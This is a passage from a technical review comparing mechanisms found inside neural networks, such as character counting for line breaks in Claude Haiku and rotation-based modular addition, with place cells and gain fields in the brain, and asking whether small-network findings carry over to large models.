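They also replaced the count at the end of the aluminum example by subtracting the average activity for 42 characters and adding the average for another count, in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace altered whether the model broke the line. Replacing the number of characters remaining had the same effect. However, the published replacement results come from this one example.

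Another test, which tuning curves alone would not have suggested, used the mechanism to predict a mistake. In files that list changes to computer code, the symbols @@ can mark a place from which to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to @@ as well as to the previous line break. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, these heads shifted attention away from the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the next break, which had originally had a probability of 0.79. They then tried 180 two-character insertions. Most had a moderate effect, while a few, mainly symbols used in code, had a large one. The effect tended to be larger when the insertion drew more attention away from the line breaks.

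*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar ablation in another set of experiments. Removing the count subspace at layer 5 greatly increased the error in placing line breaks, especially in wide lines, while removing random directions did not. Removing only a helix (a circle plus a straight axis) fitted to the curve had little effect in narrow lines but increased the error as lines grew wider. The helix may therefore leave out part of the code the model uses.

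### How much are the features like place cells?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells on a one-dimensional track. Another family of features responds to the number of characters remaining, and they compare these to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. They acknowledge that "the analogies are not perfect".

The features resemble place cells in that each responds to a limited range of positions, neighbouring ranges overlap, and together the ranges cover the whole line. The ranges also widen as the count grows, as the tuning curves of number-selective neurons do. However, Gurnee and colleagues did not compare the features with recordings from neurons, for example by measuring whether the ranges widen at the same rate.

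A more serious difference is that a dictionary finds the feature directions, and its training can itself produce overlapping ranges. Suppose a model's activity lies on a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Four features pointing up, down, left and right can reproduce every point exactly. A point halfway between two of them needs two activations of 0.71, or 1.41 in total. With twelve features spaced 30° apart, a halfway point needs two activations of 0.52, or 1.04 in total. Many dictionaries penalise this total, so training favours the twelve features, each active over a short stretch of the circle, even though the activity spans only two dimensions.

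*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that if networks represent continuous quantities as populations of place cells do, many localised features should cover each curve. This seems right, but finding such features is weak evidence that the model contains place-like units, because a sparse autoencoder may produce them from a curve however the model came to form it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle and found that they could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with localised features.

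Gurnee and colleagues also considered whether larger dictionaries would cut the curve into ever finer pieces. They found very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, so the ten features are not peculiar to one dictionary. But all these dictionaries favoured sparse activity, which could explain the localised responses. The interventions don't rule this out, because they changed positions on the curve, not the activity of individual features.

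The evidence for the curve is much stronger than the evidence for the ten features as separate parts of the model. Place cells also represent an animal's position collectively, so the similarity may hold between populations even if no unit in Haiku resembles a place cell.

*From Text to Space* (2025) looked for place-like responses in single units. A language model navigated a grid of 25 squares described in text, and in each layer the activity of hundreds to thousands of units correlated significantly with the agent's presence in particular squares. Correlation is a much looser criterion than firing mainly in one place. If the text gives coordinates, for instance, a unit that responds to the number 3 will correlate with some squares without representing space. The study therefore also looked for units that kept the same preference when the description changed, including units for squares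 at the border. It found them mainly in layers 8 to 18.

The representation a model forms also depends on what it learns to predict. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on text about moving around a grid. The model that learned to predict random walks developed a map-like representation of the grid, while models trained to produce the shortest path to a goal relied on the directions in the input throughout their layers. Like the networks that path integrate without grid cells, these models did not need one particular spatial code to navigate successfully.

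### Is an attention score a gain field?

The line-breaking task is close to the one Zipser and Andersen gave their network in 1988, except that Haiku subtracts the character count from the line width instead of adding two positions. As with their Gaussian target, adding a function of one quantity to a function of the other cannot produce a response that peaks at one value of the result, such as 15 characters remaining.

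The final step, deciding whether the word fits, is easier. It depends only on whether the remaining space exceeds the word's length, so a sum with a threshold is enough. Haiku seems to multiply to find the remaining space, then add to make this decision.

The multiplication takes place in the attention score. In the invented two-dimensional head, the score is

cos(2° × (count + 5)) × cos(2° × width) + sin(2° × (count + 5)) × sin(2° × width)

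Each of the two products works like a gain field. The count determines the shape of the response, and the width scales it without moving the peak, although a negative scaling factor turns the peak into a trough. But neither product is the activity of a unit, because the head computes only their sum. Later layers therefore cannot use the products separately.

Many outputs can share Pouget and Sejnowski's basis functions, whereas an attention head's weights fix a single combination, so a different offset needs a different head, as Gurnee and colleagues found. A head's score also peaks at a larger count as the line gets wider. In this respect, the attention head corresponds to a head-centred output unit in the 1988 network, whose retinal peak shifted with eye position, rather than to a hidden unit with a gain field.

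Gurnee and colleagues' appendix describes three features that respond to the same range of counts, from about 20 to 45 characters. The first responds at all line widths, the second mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly when the line is nearly full. The second looks like a gain field, with line width in place of eye position. Gurnee and colleagues present the three as a case of feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one feature into several. They don't test whether width scales the second feature's response without moving its peak. The feature could also produce this pattern by adding the count and width signals, because it applies a threshold to a weighted sum.

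Nobody seems to have directly shown that a language model, or a model that handles both images and text, learns gain fields. *GAIN* (2026) describes a method for adapting a language model to a new subject by multiplying each input to the attention output weights by its own factor, and likens this to gain modulation in the brain. However, the designers built this scaling in. It is also equivalent to changing the model's weights, so it doesn't vary with a second quantity in the input, whereas the gain in a gain field can vary with eye position from trial to trial.

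*Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (2025) applies an idea from transformers to the brain, proposing that groups of cortical neurons could compute attention if cells in the upper layers controlled the gain of cells in the deeper ones. It cites experiments in which upper-layer cells do have this effect. The proposal shows how gain modulation could implement attention, but not that the brain uses it this way or that a trained transformer contains gain fields.

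A direct test for gain fields would vary two quantities independently and apply the same criterion used for parietal neurons. The quantities could be count and width, or an object's position in an image and the stated direction of a camera. The test would also need an untrained network as a control, because gated neurons multiply even before training.

### Line breaks in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in freely available models. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks. It also fitted a weighted sum to estimate the character count from each layer's activations.

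| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² for the count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (accuracy for four sizes) | 12–20% | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 |

Most of the models had a smooth, ordered curve, but GPT-2's was less regular. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, some dictionary features responded to a limited range of character counts, with peaks at 62 and 69 in two examples. The curves were simpler than Haiku's, since three directions usually accounted for at least 94% of the variance. The count was easiest to read in later layers than it was in Haiku, most often layers 3 to 6.

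The largest GPT-2 model did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain the ability. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more, which is plausible but untested, because the GPT-2 and Pythia families also differ in other ways. Storing the count is not enough either, since the smaller Pythia model represents it about as well as the larger one but predicts far fewer line breaks. Perhaps the smaller model is worse at comparing the count with the width or at predicting the next word.

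T-Tech's replication is limited because it wrapped every document at 150 characters. At a fixed width, the number of characters remaining is always about 150 minus the count, so a feature that peaks at 62 characters could equally be tuned to 88 characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using many widths. T-Tech also did not intervene on the curve or examine the attention heads, so it replicated the representation of position but not the mechanism that uses it.

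### Brackets, tables and numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activity for each value of a quantity and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance between the averages. For the Gemma models, they also took the 20 dictionary features that varied most with each quantity. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its average.

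| Quantity | Directions needed, all three models | Selective features out of 20, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 | 15 |
| Column in a table | 1 | Not listed |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 | 7 |
| Row in a table | 1–4 | 8 |
| Size of a number | 4–5 | 12 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that simple curves with place-like features appear when the model can compute the quantity from the current token, as they believe it can for bracket depth and table columns. Quantities that depend on more of the text have more complicated representations. The features' tuning curves for numbers were erratic.

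The explanation is doubtful, because an opening bracket can occur at any depth and a column separator in any column, so the model has to use earlier tokens to determine the depth or column. The bracket result is also weaker than it looks in the table. In the illustrated layer, depth 0 has a distinct direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One direction can then hold most of the variance because it separates depth 0 from the rest. Of the three example features, one responds to depth 0, one increases steadily with depth, and one peaks at the greatest depth. None is tuned to a middle value, whereas most place cells on a track would be.

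Bassi and Tomar tested the directions they found by replacing a token's activity along three of them with the activity of a token that had a different value. In Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the accuracy of a decoder for table columns from 92% to about 18%, while replacing activity along three random directions had almost no effect. They call this causal confirmation in their conference abstract, but in the paper they say more carefully that the test concerns where the information is, not whether the model's predictions depend on it. A large drop is unsurprising, because they chose the directions along which the values differ most.

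The study also reports that attention heads in Qwen3-4B "twist" the representation of indentation much more than those in the Gemma models. The twist score measures how much a head changes the relative distances between values. A pure rotation leaves these distances unchanged and would score zero, even if it aligned a count with a line width as Haiku's heads do. None of the study's four tasks requires comparing two quantities in this way, so it doesn't test whether other models use Haiku's mechanism.

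Ordered representations seem common. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that digits, months and size adjectives each lie in rank order within a few dimensions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each category has its own subspace, so the model doesn't appear to use one general direction for order. But a representation can be in rank order without having place-like features, since points along a straight line are also in order.

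### Features the next token does not need

Haiku represents the character count in the middle of a line, where the count has little bearing on the next token and removing the count subspace does little harm. Why would a model trained only to predict the next token learn to compute the count there?

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify three ways training can strengthen a feature at a given token. The feature may help predict the next token directly. It may help at later tokens, which can retrieve it through attention, an effect they call pre-caching. Or it may be useful at other positions and appear at this one too because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, which they call circuit sharing. The training signal for any position and layer is exactly the sum of these three parts.

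Rofin and colleagues tested the idea by blocking parts of the training signal. In one task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed the letter A in the first half. To predict the second half, a small transformer had to mark which tokens in the first half followed an A, although this did not help it predict the first half itself. When they blocked the training signal from later tokens, the model could not learn the task. The feature marking tokens that followed an A was most poorly represented in the first half when they blocked this signal and also used separate weights for the two halves.

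A transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented both the squares that affect which moves are legal next and the squares that don't, but it represented the first kind more accurately. For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part of the training signal had no detectable effect on the representation, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both strengthened it. This helps explain why the model represents the board incompletely but still better than chance.

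Circuit sharing could explain why Haiku computes the count throughout a line, since the weights that produce it near the end also operate in the middle. Pre-caching is a more likely explanation for why each line-break token stores the line width, because later tokens retrieve it to detect the end of their own line. The width may also be useful immediately, because if a line ends early, the next word was probably too long to fit. Gurnee and colleagues found features that carry this information.

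Two other results from Rofin and colleagues fit this explanation, although they did not study line breaking. In a small model trained on children's stories, simple grammatical features developed without pre-caching, but pre-caching contributed to a feature for a token's position in the story. In Gemma 2, they silenced dictionary features and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. Features with an unusually large or small share of their effect on later predictions often concerned code or the formal structure of text.

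Even very small models can learn to break lines, so one could train such a model on wrapped text while blocking the training signal from later tokens. If pre-caching produces the representation of line width, blocking that signal should weaken or remove the representation and make the model place line breaks less accurately.

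## Do findings from small networks hold in large ones?

An experiment on a small line-breaking model would help explain Haiku only if both models used the same method to break lines. Most of the networks with neuron-like units are also small. The 1988 network had nine hidden units, and Cueva and Wei's had 100. To apply a finding from such a network to a large model, researchers need to know whether the small network would reach the same solution if they trained it again, and whether the large model uses that solution. Whether networks resemble the brain more as they grow is a separate question.

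### Does retraining a network give the same solution?

Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks to measure how much solutions vary (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024). The four tasks were remembering the latest signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating a sine wave, and path integration. The 50 networks in each set started from different random weights, and each network's training stopped once its error fell below a fixed level for the task.

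They compared the networks in three ways. For behaviour, they doubled the delay or the trial length and measured how much the errors differed between networks. For dynamics, they compared how activity changes from one moment to the next, allowing for a rotation of one network's activity. For weights, they reordered the units to make two networks' connections as similar as possible, then measured the remaining difference.

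| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Training that alters the hidden units' responses more | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty favouring few or simply structured connections | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The first row supports Cao and Yamins's argument that hard tasks leave fewer solutions, but only for the population as a whole. The comparison treats dynamics that differ only by a rotation as the same, so it can miss differences in how single units are tuned. The tasks were also mostly made harder by running more copies of the same task side by side, although a longer delay and an additional output had the same effect.

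Whether findings from small networks hold in larger ones depends on how the larger networks are trained. A wide network starts with so many random responses that it can often solve the task by changing them very little. Different networks then keep different starting responses, so widening an ordinary recurrent network can make the solutions more varied. Huang and colleagues claim that larger networks agree more, but they limit this claim to networks whose weight scale and learning rate were adjusted so that training changed the responses equally at every width. In a very wide version of the 1988 network, ordinary training might barely change the hidden units, leaving them with whatever gain fields the random weights had produced.

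Even when 50 networks agree, the task may allow other solutions that ordinary training rarely finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looked for them by penalising each new network if a weighted sum of an earlier network's activity could predict the new network's. It reports that the new networks still learned the tasks, but they held information in constantly changing patterns of activity instead of the usual steady states, and some did better in difficult conditions outside the training range. Agreement among networks is therefore weaker evidence about the brain, since an animal that learns differently might arrive at one of the rarer solutions.

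### A different curve, a different circuit

The choice of activation function can also change the solution. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) compared the sigmoid, tanh and ReLU. Tanh has a similar shape to the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1, while ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They trained 100 networks of 100 units for each function, with and without Dale's law. In the main task, the network received signals about motion and colour, and a cue indicated which of the two should determine its choice of left or right.

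Tolmachev and Engel then fitted small, simplified circuits to the ten best networks of each kind. In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue inhibited the units that carried the irrelevant signal. In the tanh networks, it pushed those units close to their maximum activity, where further input hardly changes it. In an invented example, the cue subtracts 2 from the input of a ReLU unit and adds 2 to the input of a tanh unit. The table shows how much the irrelevant signal then changes each unit's activity.

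| Strength of the irrelevant signal | Inhibited ReLU unit | Nearly saturated tanh unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (within the training range) | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 (beyond it) | 3 | 0.04 |

Both units ignore the weak signal, so normal trials would not distinguish the two circuits. A strong signal overcomes the inhibition but has almost no effect on the saturated unit. As this predicts, strong irrelevant signals biased the choices of the full ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of the full tanh networks. Strong irrelevant signals also affect people, for example when they try to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. That makes the inhibitory circuit a better model of human behaviour on this point, although many other mechanisms would also fail under a strong distraction.

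The activation function can even determine whether it is useful to study single units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes networks trained on 11 tasks. The test was whether removing one part of a network could damage one task but not another, and removing a different part could damage the second task but not the first. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the separation score was 0.59 for groups of units and at least 0.70 for groups of directions. With tanh, the score was 0.00 for units, although a search for directions did find separate parts.

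### The same picture from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The second had the same layout but started from new random weights, and Kumar and colleagues trained it to reproduce the first one's picture pixel by pixel.

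The bred network and the trained network produce pictures that look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and some single weights control recognisable features such as the height of the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight usually distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity separately in several places, and entangled because changing one property disturbs others.

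The trained network could be orderly along directions that its units do not reveal, as the tanh networks were. Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing the weights along random directions, a method that does not depend on how one views the units. The bred network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its structure.

It is much less clear that large models have the same problem. The trained network was given only one picture, so storing the symmetry in a reusable form had no benefit. Picbreeder's visitors chose among varied offspring for many generations, which probably favoured networks whose variations looked sensible. A language model encounters the same regularity in many contexts, so it benefits more from reusing one mechanism.

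Kumar and colleagues cite errors by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a sign of fracture. They report that it correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. The model may have used separate mechanisms for stationery and animals, or a single mechanism that received worse information about the animals. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture could remain. That is possible, but if the errors disappear, only evidence from inside those models could show it.

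### Addition by rotation

Addition is a good case for tracing one mechanism from a small network to a large one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. This is called modular addition, and it works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data to answer new pairs correctly.

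Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents each number as an angle on several dials. On one dial, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 360° × k/113 and k is a whole number. The network then combines the two numbers according to the standard formulas

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score that adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the dials. The cosine is greatest when the angle of c equals the sum of the other two angles.

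For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which becomes 17 after subtracting 113. On the dial with k = 14, each step of one turns the hand by 44.6°, which puts 70 at 242° and 60 at 156°. The angles add up to 398°, or 38° after a full turn, and 17 is also at 38°. But 25 is only 3° away on this dial, so the network needs other dials to rule it out. It used five in total, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives all five equal weight for simplicity.

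| Possible answer | Score from the dial with k = 14 | Score from all five dials |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

Each product in these formulas works like a gain field, as in the hypothetical attention head that compared a character count with a line width. Nanda and colleagues found that sines and cosines of a single dial, including such products, described most of the network's neurons well.

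The explanation of this small network is nearly complete. The five dials accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. Removing them reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Related small models have similar mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures.

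Even for this task, networks can differ in how many frequencies they use and how they combine them, although the use of angles recurs. In its review of earlier work, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple layered networks used many more frequencies than one-layer transformers did, and that changing the training settings led to different circuits.

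### Does a language model add in the same way?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have six to eight billion parameters. They gave the models ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, answered 80.5% correctly.

They approximated the model's activity for a number a as a fixed weighted combination of nine values: a itself, and the pair

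cos(360° × a/T), sin(360° × a/T)

for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each T gives a dial that turns once every T numbers, and a adds a straight axis. Together these trace a helix. To add 47 and 38, the ten-number dial combines 252° and 288° into 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the angle for a last digit of 5. The hundred-number dial combines 169.2° and 136.8° into 306°, the angle for 85. All four dials give the same angles for 185, so the model needs the straight axis or some other signal of size to rule it out.

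To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and replaced the model's activity for that number. They measured how much the replacement raised the score of the original sum's answer, at the layer where the effect was largest.

| Replacement for the wrong number's activity | Rise in the correct answer's score |
|---|---|
| Actual activity for the right number | 8.34 |
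| Helix (nine values) | 7.21 |
| Four dials without the straight axis | 6.83 |
| Nine directions of greatest variance | 6.13 |
| Powers of a, from a to a⁹ | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. For multiplying a number by 1.5, the share fell to 66%, and the nine directions of greatest variance did better than the helix. GPT-J probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

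The model adds in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the most important 1% of the feed-forward neurons and set the rest to their average activity, the model still completed 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs of selected neurons with values calculated from the helices, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. If both figures apply to the same neurons, the calculated values reproduce about 60% of the full model's performance, which is substantial but far from the nearly complete account of the small network.

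Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model starts with helices for the two numbers and ends with one for their sum, but they could not isolate the most important step, which is how it combines them. It might multiply sines and cosines as in Nanda's formulas, or use another method. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, which they suspect is due to its gated neurons. Other researchers have argued that language models add by using many narrow rules of thumb instead of one algorithm, though a model could do some of both.

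### Periodic numbers without a clock

Finding periods of 2, 5 and 10 in a language model is not enough to show that it adds by rotation. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found these periods in the number representations of every language model it examined and in older word vectors. The periods also appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people favour round numbers.

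Fu and colleagues tested whether the periods were usable by training models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and checking whether a linear decoder could recover a number's last digit from its token vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored at chance, although its period of ten was stronger than the transformer's.

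A strong period in a representation can be useless for decoding. Suppose a model stores a number as a single value, equal to half the number, rounded down, plus 1 if the number is odd. The numbers 0 to 5 then become 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The values for odd numbers are 1 higher on average than those for even numbers, so the representation has a period of two. But a value of 1 could mean 1 or 2, and a value of 2 could mean 3 or 4, so a decoder often cannot determine whether the number is odd.

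In another test, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The periods remained, but decoding fell to chance. Periods can therefore appear even when the numbers in the text are random, just as face units can appear in an untrained network. This does not overturn Kantamneni and Tegmark's main result, which is based on how the model's answers changed when they altered its activity.

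### When does a mechanism carry over?

The best evidence that findings carry over to larger models comes from related models of similar size. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that uses the important parts of a smaller model to predict those of a larger one. Across six tasks, the method worked best when predicting from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to the 3-billion-parameter one. It worked less well across larger differences in size and in the Qwen 2.5 family. For some pairs of models, the predicted parts preserved the larger model's behaviour better than parts chosen by directly estimating the importance of each one, so a small model may sometimes be a better guide to which parts of a larger model matter.

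For a finding to carry over from one model to another, similar architecture may matter more than similar size. Older transformers give every attention head its own keys and values, while many newer ones make several heads share them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared the two designs on three tasks. In models with shared keys and values, performance depended mostly on one or two heads. In the older design, it depended on tens to hundreds of heads, and the most important heads changed between easy and hard inputs. A researcher who found a single crucial head in a small model could therefore be wrong to expect one in a larger model of the other design.

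The form of the training problems also matters. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition and found that usable circles formed when the numbers took up several tokens. The model then had to compute each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000. When the whole answer was one token, the result depended on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models trained on ordinary text. Such models can acquire circles from the way numbers occur together with words and other numbers. A small network and a language model can therefore form similar representations for different reasons.

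Even within one model, a circuit may not work on a slightly different version of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of task variants, which differed, for example, in the position of the relevant item in the text. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. If a circuit found in a small model fails in a larger one, a researcher should therefore check how well it transfers between task variants in the small model before attributing the failure to size.

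These studies support the idea that general strategies, such as representing numbers as angles, carry over to large networks more than the idea that particular units do. The small network's angles made 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 full turns over its range of numbers, while GPT-J's follow the decimal system. It remains conjecture that a sufficiently hard task would make large models agree unit by unit, that larger models outgrow the disorder in Kumar's skull network, or that gain fields in a small network predict gain fields in a language model.

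### Do larger networks resemble the brain more?

Huang's larger networks resembled one another more, but they could still all differ from the brain. Researchers have more chances to compare vision models with brains, because they have recorded responses to the same images in both. But the result can depend on the measure, the brain area and the training images, so ranking published models cannot isolate the effect of size.

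Regression favours large models even if training has not improved them. Suppose that responses to images depend on 1,000 independent properties, and that a neuron and all the units in a model combine these properties with random weights. Given enough images, a weighted sum of 100 units will explain about 10% of the neuron's variance, and a weighted sum of 500 will explain about 50%. But the correlation between the neuron and the best single unit barely changes, from about 0.08 among 100 units to 0.10 among 500. Comparing every model with an untrained version of the same size would show that the apparent progress in regression came from size rather than training.

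The effect of size may also depend on which brain area the network is compared with. A larger image classifier might more closely match areas that respond to objects without becoming more like area 7a, where neurons' responses also depend on gaze. Larger models are often trained on larger and more varied image collections, which can have their own effect. Baek's networks gained more selective face units when the training images included a face class, with no change in the network's size. Measuring the effect of size alone would require training several sizes of the same model on the same images.

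The training objective also matters, and it need not involve labels or brain data. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Raugel and colleagues in which self-supervised vision models came to correspond to the brain without being optimised to do so. The paper also notes that most vision models take in a whole image at once, whereas people move their eyes to inspect one part at a time. Enlarging such a model cannot give it gain fields for eye position, because it has no eye position to represent.

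Their own model does move its gaze. Its input is sharp only near the point of fixation, and it learns where to look next and combines the glimpses in a memory laid out like the image. But the designers built in the step that places each glimpse at the correct location in that memory, so even a larger version would not have to learn the kind of conversion that the 1988 network had to learn.
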